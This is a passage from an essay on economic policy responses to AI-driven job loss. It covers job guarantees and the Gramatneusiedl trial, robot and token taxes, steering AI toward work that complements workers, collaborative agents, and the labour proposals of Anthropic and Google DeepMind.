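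Sperling does not want staffing rules for companies. He writes that a democratic economy "should not dictate private sector hiring or firing decisions". The reserved-task calculation gives this preference some support. If a government job guarantee hired every worker at 8.7, the private economy would lose only the 1 that they used to produce. Output would be at least 100, even if their new work produced nothing useful, compared with 87 under a rule reserving a tenth of all tasks.

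But it would give workers much less power over companies. Public employees could strike, but private production would continue without them. A guarantee would help people who still have private jobs, because they could leave a bad employer. In October, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal guarantee paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). At that rate, a full-time worker would earn $52,000 a year, and private employers would have to match it or offer something better. They might also replace more people with agents.

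Someone would also have to cover the cost. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, proposes a mass employment programme funded by taxes on AI companies. Anthropic (2026), in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work*, concentrates on financial support because it considers this the more tractable problem, but it calls such support insufficient and wants society to keep looking for ways to stay at full employment.

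### The trial in Gramatneusiedl

The best evidence on guaranteed jobs in a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. It includes Marienthal, the site of a famous study of the effects of unemployment after a factory closure put most residents out of work in the Great Depression. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident of the town who had been out of work for a year or more, or soon would have been.

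Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the trial and measured its effects in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town. All earned at least the minimum wage for their industry. Participation was voluntary, and everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it.

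Kasy and Lehner randomly divided the first 62 participants into two groups, one of which started four months after the other. Comparing the groups showed the effect of having a job a few months into the programme. Kasy and Lehner also compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, to check whether the guarantee helped participants at the expense of their neighbours.

Participants had higher and more secure incomes, a more structured day, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Most of these gains lasted in later years. Participants' physical health hardly changed. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise systematically. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, the short-term rate would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%. People who had recently lost their jobs did not stop looking for work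 while they waited to qualify, and they left unemployment faster than people in the comparison towns.

The budget was €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant a year, according to Lehner (2023). The extra cost was much smaller because many participants would otherwise have received benefits. The employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28%, and participants' incomes rose by as much as the additional spending.

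These results weaken the common objection that public jobs are only a costly way to hide unemployment, and suggest that a job can give someone a sense of purpose even if the government created it for them. But the participants were a small group of long-term unemployed people in a town where most of their neighbours still had ordinary jobs. AI might displace people with very different skills and expectations, and Sperling admits that not every programmer can or wants to become a care worker.

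A job guarantee could also have to employ far more people. At 12% unemployment, roughly the level in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for the United States, Gramatneusiedl would have had to employ about 480 people instead of 62, and the United States would need about 20 million guaranteed jobs. The nearest precedent is the Civil Works Administration, which hired some four million Americans, about 8% of the workforce, in the winter of 1933–34. It built and repaired roads, schools and airports, but President Roosevelt closed it that spring because he was worried about the cost.

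## Taxes, subsidies and the direction of AI development

Governments can also change what people and agents cost and let companies choose between them, which leaves companies more freedom than a staffing rule. They can tax agents, subsidise jobs, or fund research into AI that makes workers more valuable. But a tax or subsidy will save a job only if the gap in cost between the person and the agent is fairly small.

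### How taxes can tip the choice

Suppose an employee costs a company $100 a day, including $25 in tax, and an agent that does the same work costs $90, including $5 in tax. The company saves $10 a day by using the agent. But before tax, the employee costs $75 and the agent $85, so the agent uses $10 more in resources. The government also loses $20 a day in tax.

If the agent were taxed at the same rate as the employee, a third of the pre-tax cost, it would cost $113 and the company would keep the employee. If better technology cut the agent's pre-tax cost to $30, the company would replace her even at equal rates, because the agent would be cheaper before tax as well.

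The actual tax gap is similar. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They estimate that the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

The rate on equipment is low largely because companies can deduct its cost from their profits quickly. Say a company buys a $100 machine that will bring in $110 a year later, and the tax on profits is 21%. If it deducts the full $100 at once, it saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. It then pays $23.10 in tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, a 10% return on $79, which is the same return it would earn without the tax. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the tax system subsidises the purchase. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) cites Revana Sharfuddin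 of the Mercatus Center, who points out that American companies can deduct AI systems immediately but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The employment gain amounts to millions of jobs, but the gain in labour share is small compared with the 15-point fall in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The figures also apply only loosely to AI agents, because a company that rents an agent deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages. The quick deduction for equipment goes to the data centre's owner, and helps the agent's user only if it lowers the price.

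Instead of taxing the agent more, the government could tax the employee less. If it cut the tax on her job by $11 a day, she would cost $89 and keep the job, and the government would collect $14 from her instead of $5 from the agent. But a general cut would also give employers the same $11 for every job that was never at risk. It would pay for itself only if companies would otherwise automate more than 55% of the jobs it covered.

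A credit aimed at threatened jobs would cost less. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a blog post for tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes tax credits lasting several years for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. A tax office also cannot easily tell which workers a company would otherwise have laid off, and every employer has a reason to claim as many as possible.

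### Whether to tax automation

Economists have traditionally opposed taxes on particular machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn or spend rather than companies' inputs. A tax on robots makes production less efficient, while a tax on the income of the people who gain from robots can raise the same money without that loss of efficiency.

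One of the conditions is that the government can tax each kind of income separately, which real governments can't do. They can see that someone earns little but often not why, so they struggle to compensate the people whom automation has hurt. A tax on robots can then help, because it directly supports those people's wages.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) concludes that a tax on robots should be temporary. In its model, older people in routine jobs can no longer change occupation, but young people have yet to choose one. The tax protects the older workers' pay. If it continued after they retired, it would mainly encourage young people to enter occupations that machines do better, so the best tax eventually falls to zero. This conclusion depends on young people having other occupations to enter. If AI agents learn to do non-routine jobs too, a tax with a fixed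 end date could expire just as more people needed it.

The best tax may also be small. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how industrial robots had affected American wages to estimate a best tax of between 1% and 3.7%. A 3.7% tax would raise the price of the $90 agent to about $93, and the company would still automate. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax can fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because it depends on how much one more robot would widen the wage gap rather than on how wide the gap already is.

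With AI, the tax might need to start later. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should begin taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Until then, cognitive workers are typically better paid, so supporting their wages would do little for equality. After that point, a tax on AI supports the pay of cognitive workers who are falling behind and gives them a reason to stay in cognitive jobs.

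*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that automation can hurt even the companies that automate. Suppose ten companies all sell to the same workers, and one of them replaces an employee who earned $50,000 a year with an agent that costs $20,000. She used to spend $40,000 a year, split equally among the ten companies, and we assume all of it was profit. Her employer saves $30,000 and loses $4,000 in sales, so it gains $26,000, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales, so they all end up poorer.

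A tax on profits doesn't help, because it takes the same fraction whether or not the company automates. At 30%, it cuts the gain from automating from $26,000 to $18,200, so automating is still profitable. A basic income raises everyone's sales but doesn't change the company's choice either. A tax of $36,000 for each worker replaced would make the company bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, retraining workers and giving them shares in the company help only partly.

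The argument's weak point is that the money may still be spent. If the owners spend their $30,000 saving and the agent's maker spends its $20,000 at the same ten companies, total sales don't fall. The argument therefore works best if owners save most of what they gain, or in a recession that governments and central banks fail to counteract.

Any such tax also needs a definition of automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think a robot tax would be hard to define, administer and justify. A new company that uses agents from its first day replaces nobody, so a tax on layoffs would spare it while penalising an older competitor that lays off staff. A tax on layoffs would also miss the jobs that employers never fill, which account for much of the apparent job loss so far.

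South Korea's "robot tax" avoided the problem. In 2017 the government announced that it would reduce an existing tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points, so it only had to decide which purchases to subsidize. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, an evaluation of the policy suggests that it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

### The token tax

A separate reason to tax AI is that governments depend on taxing work. Labour taxes provide two-thirds of American federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). If a government takes 30% of pay and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, its revenue from work falls from 18% of national income to 13.5%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, faster growth makes up for almost all of the lost revenue, but many more people would need support.

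*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals to tax capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, which is to add a percentage tax to that charge. With a 10% tax, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is, so countries with no AI industry would also collect some money. Small AI companies would be exempt.

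AI models often run in data centres owned by another company, which already records how much computing each customer uses. The data centre company would check the number of tokens the AI company reported against its own logs. If the two figures could not be reconciled, it would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. Norway uses a similar method for oil, taxing it at a standard price so that companies cannot report an artificially low one. As a last resort, outside auditors could inspect the model itself.

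An AI company could cheat by reporting the same text as fewer tokens, hiding tokens that the model used while reasoning, or claiming that a cheap model had done an expensive model's work. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to check token counts reliably from outside the company or how to set the standard rates. A user could also avoid the tax by running a free model on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users, but that would be a large undertaking to enforce a sales tax.

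Much of this checking may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office needs the size of the bill, and customers have their own record of what they paid. Token counts matter only if the tax is a fixed amount per token. Irwin and colleagues favour taxing tokens rather than computing operations because more efficient software might halve the operations needed to write a page without changing the number of tokens. But competition would probably halve the price of the page too, and a percentage tax would fall with it.

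A greater difficulty for protecting jobs is that the tax would cover only final consumers. Someone who asked an agent to plan a holiday would pay it, but a company that replaced its bookkeepers with agents would not. Irwin and colleagues describe the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to put human and automated labour on an equal footing. The exemption removes that effect where it matters most, when companies decide whether to replace workers. In the opening example, the agent would still cost the company $90.

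The exemption follows *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which focuses on raising revenue and sets aside taxes meant to change behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to replace labour taxes as the main source of revenue if work loses its value. They would tax AI services only when a consumer buys them, because taxing tokens that companies use in production would discourage investment, as the theory of Diamond and Mirrlees implies.

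Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for an economy in which AI systems produce most things and also absorb a growing share of them, for example by building more data centres. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so they think taxes on compute and robots make sense at this stage, though not before. They compare the AI systems' capital to a stock that people can harvest. If people take too much now, it grows more slowly and there is less to take later. In a simple version, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. A 4% tax on $100 trillion of capital would raise $4 trillion a year, and the stock would keep growing as long as it returned more than 4%.

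### Steering what companies invent

A tax on agents affects which existing tools companies buy. Governments could also influence which new tools developers build. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that this is worth doing when it is expensive to compensate the people hurt by a new technology.

Suppose developers could build one of two tools. The first automates work, so owners gain $15 billion and workers lose $5 billion. The second helps workers, so owners gain $4 billion and workers gain $3 billion. The first adds $10 billion to the economy and the second only $7 billion. If transfers were free, the government should allow the first tool and move $8 billion from owners to workers. Workers would then gain $3 billion, as with the second tool, and owners would gain $7 billion instead of $4 billion. But taxes discourage some production, so each dollar transferred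 costs owners more than a dollar. If it costs them more than about $1.38, owners are better off with the second tool and workers are no worse off.

Korinek and Stiglitz judge whether an invention is good for workers partly by whether it helps them do their jobs, but they also consider how well paid the affected workers are and how much of the product's cost is labour. A device that helped care assistants lift patients would do well on both counts. A tool that made well-paid traders more productive would do less to reduce inequality.

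As technology devalues work, steering its development at first becomes more useful because more people need protection. Past a certain point the benefits of steering decline, since a tool can't raise workers' pay much if their work has little value. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that governments should then rely more on redistribution and steer invention towards human well-being instead of productivity.

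Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, are stricter about which inventions count as good for workers. They divide new technologies into five kinds:

- Some make workers more productive at what they already do. Roofers with a tool that makes them 25% faster benefit if customers order 25% more roofs. Otherwise 80 roofers can do the work of 100.
- Some make machines more productive.
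- Some automate tasks that people used to do.
- Some let beginners do what used to take an expert, which helps the beginners but lowers the value of the expertise.
- Some create new tasks that require new human expertise.

Only the last kind is clearly good for workers, because it increases demand for skills instead of making them common. By this standard, even the assistant that helped new customer-support staff catch up with experienced colleagues has mixed effects.

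*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), an earlier memo by the same three economists, proposed equal taxes on employing people and owning equipment or algorithms, and more public funding for research on tools that complement workers. It also proposed a government centre of AI expertise that could advise public schools and health services on which tools to adopt. A large public buyer can create a market for a tool that private companies have little reason to develop. But officials would have to predict whether a tool would create new tasks, which even its inventors often cannot do.

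### What a collaborative agent does differently

Most AI agents take an instruction, work alone and return a result. *AI as Collaborative Partner* (Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) describes even current attempts at human-AI teamwork as mostly supervisors giving orders, with each side working separately and speaking in turn.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) set out a research agenda for agents that work with people throughout a task. They want to build a "white-box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works. They also want agents to respond quickly, and argue that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to him rather than having a conversation.

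A lawyer reviewing a shop lease could use an ordinary AI agent, which returns a finished memo for her to accept, reject or laboriously check. A collaborative agent might first show her that it has assumed the tenant wants to stay for ten years. She knows the tenant hopes to sell the business in three, so she corrects the assumption, and the agent reconsiders which clauses matter. Because she shapes the advice before it is written, she has more of a role in deciding than if she could only approve the finished memo.

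Coding agents already extend what programmers can do, because they write source code that people can read and edit. Unger and Narayanan think these agents would have replaced software engineers if they had instead learned to produce finished programs that only a computer could read. One reason they learned to write source code is that public archives of software record how programs changed step by step. Law and medicine have few such archives, so to build similar tools, developers would have to collect records of how people in those fields work.

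A company may not be able to simply add a person to an agent built for automation. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, by David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika, argues that a tool that tries and fails to automate a task also makes a bad collaborator. It takes over the routine part and leaves a person to step in when something goes wrong, as the safety driver in Uber's test car was supposed to do. Designers therefore have to decide early whether they are building a tool to automate a task or one to collaborate with a person.

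There is little evidence yet that white-box agents would produce better results, and the experiments on human checkers are discouraging. But in most of those experiments, people judged an answer the system had already reached. Trials in which people could change the work partway through would be a fairer test.

### Whether helpful tools later replace their users

Experience with AI so far suggests that a tool that helps workers today may later replace them, although the case for steering usually assumes it will not. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2020 draft named intelligent assistants as an example of innovations that are good for workers. Five years later, Anthropic reported that people were increasingly handing whole tasks to its assistant, Claude, and collaborating with it less, and it expected the trend to speed up. The assistant had become good enough to work alone without becoming a different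 kind of product.

Chess went through a similar change. For some years after computers began beating world champions, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, and two amateurs using three computers won a well-known tournament in 2005. The strongest programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s, but the number of tellers kept rising for decades. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Although cash machines complemented tellers in this way, the number of tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers have moved to online banking.

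Collaborative agents could also add to the Codifier's Curse, since a developer can use records of the lawyer's corrections to train her replacement. Unger and Narayanan, whose own agenda depends on such records, acknowledge that companies are already rushing to collect them, often to automate the work. A contract or a law could forbid developers from training on corrections without the worker's consent, but an employer could make consent a condition of the job.

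I doubt that collaborative design can protect a job indefinitely unless the person contributes something that the agent can't learn by watching. For example, a lawyer's client may have told only her about a plan to sell the business, or may want to deal with a person. Delaying the loss of a job is still worthwhile, because a lawyer of 55 may need only ten more years of work. Guerreiro and colleagues defend a temporary robot tax on much the same grounds. Collaboration also keeps people involved in decisions in the meantime, whatever happens to their pay.

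### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would give people investment accounts, train workers and reward companies that retain them. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and support government rules and incentives to manage how fast companies displace workers. The rules would have to bind every company, because a company that slowed alone would lose business to competitors.

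Taxes on tokens, compute or AI revenue appear only as candidates for a third level, at which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Taken literally, that means higher unemployment than in 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, and in 2025 it wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. But the measures it recommends adopting immediately would mostly cost taxpayers, not AI companies, and one might even benefit AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* objects that existing government investment accounts for children can hold only index funds, not stakes in AI companies. Changing that could spread the gains from AI more widely, but it could also raise demand for shares in companies such as Anthropic.

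Google DeepMind's economists put more weight on income support. They assessed 24 interventions using an automated method, and their plan combines a negative income tax with sector-specific industrial policy. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it does not make limits on the pace of displacement a central part. Jacobs and Imas also consider how much say each policy gives people. Google sells AI models and rents out computers, so under Irwin and colleagues' proposal it would both owe the token tax and help to collect it. A government can fund a negative income tax from general revenue, without singling out AI companies.

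Some of the academics in this debate have ties to the same companies. Korinek was on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council by 2025 and now also works with its research institute, although he states in *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026) that the views are his own. Autor is a visiting fellow at Google, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*. These ties don't make their arguments wrong. Exempting companies from a token tax benefits Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, but the reasoning behind the exemption is half a century older than the company. A government that cares about jobs as well as revenue still has reason to question the exemption, because neither company currently recommends a tax that would make an AI agent more expensive for an employer choosing between one and a person.
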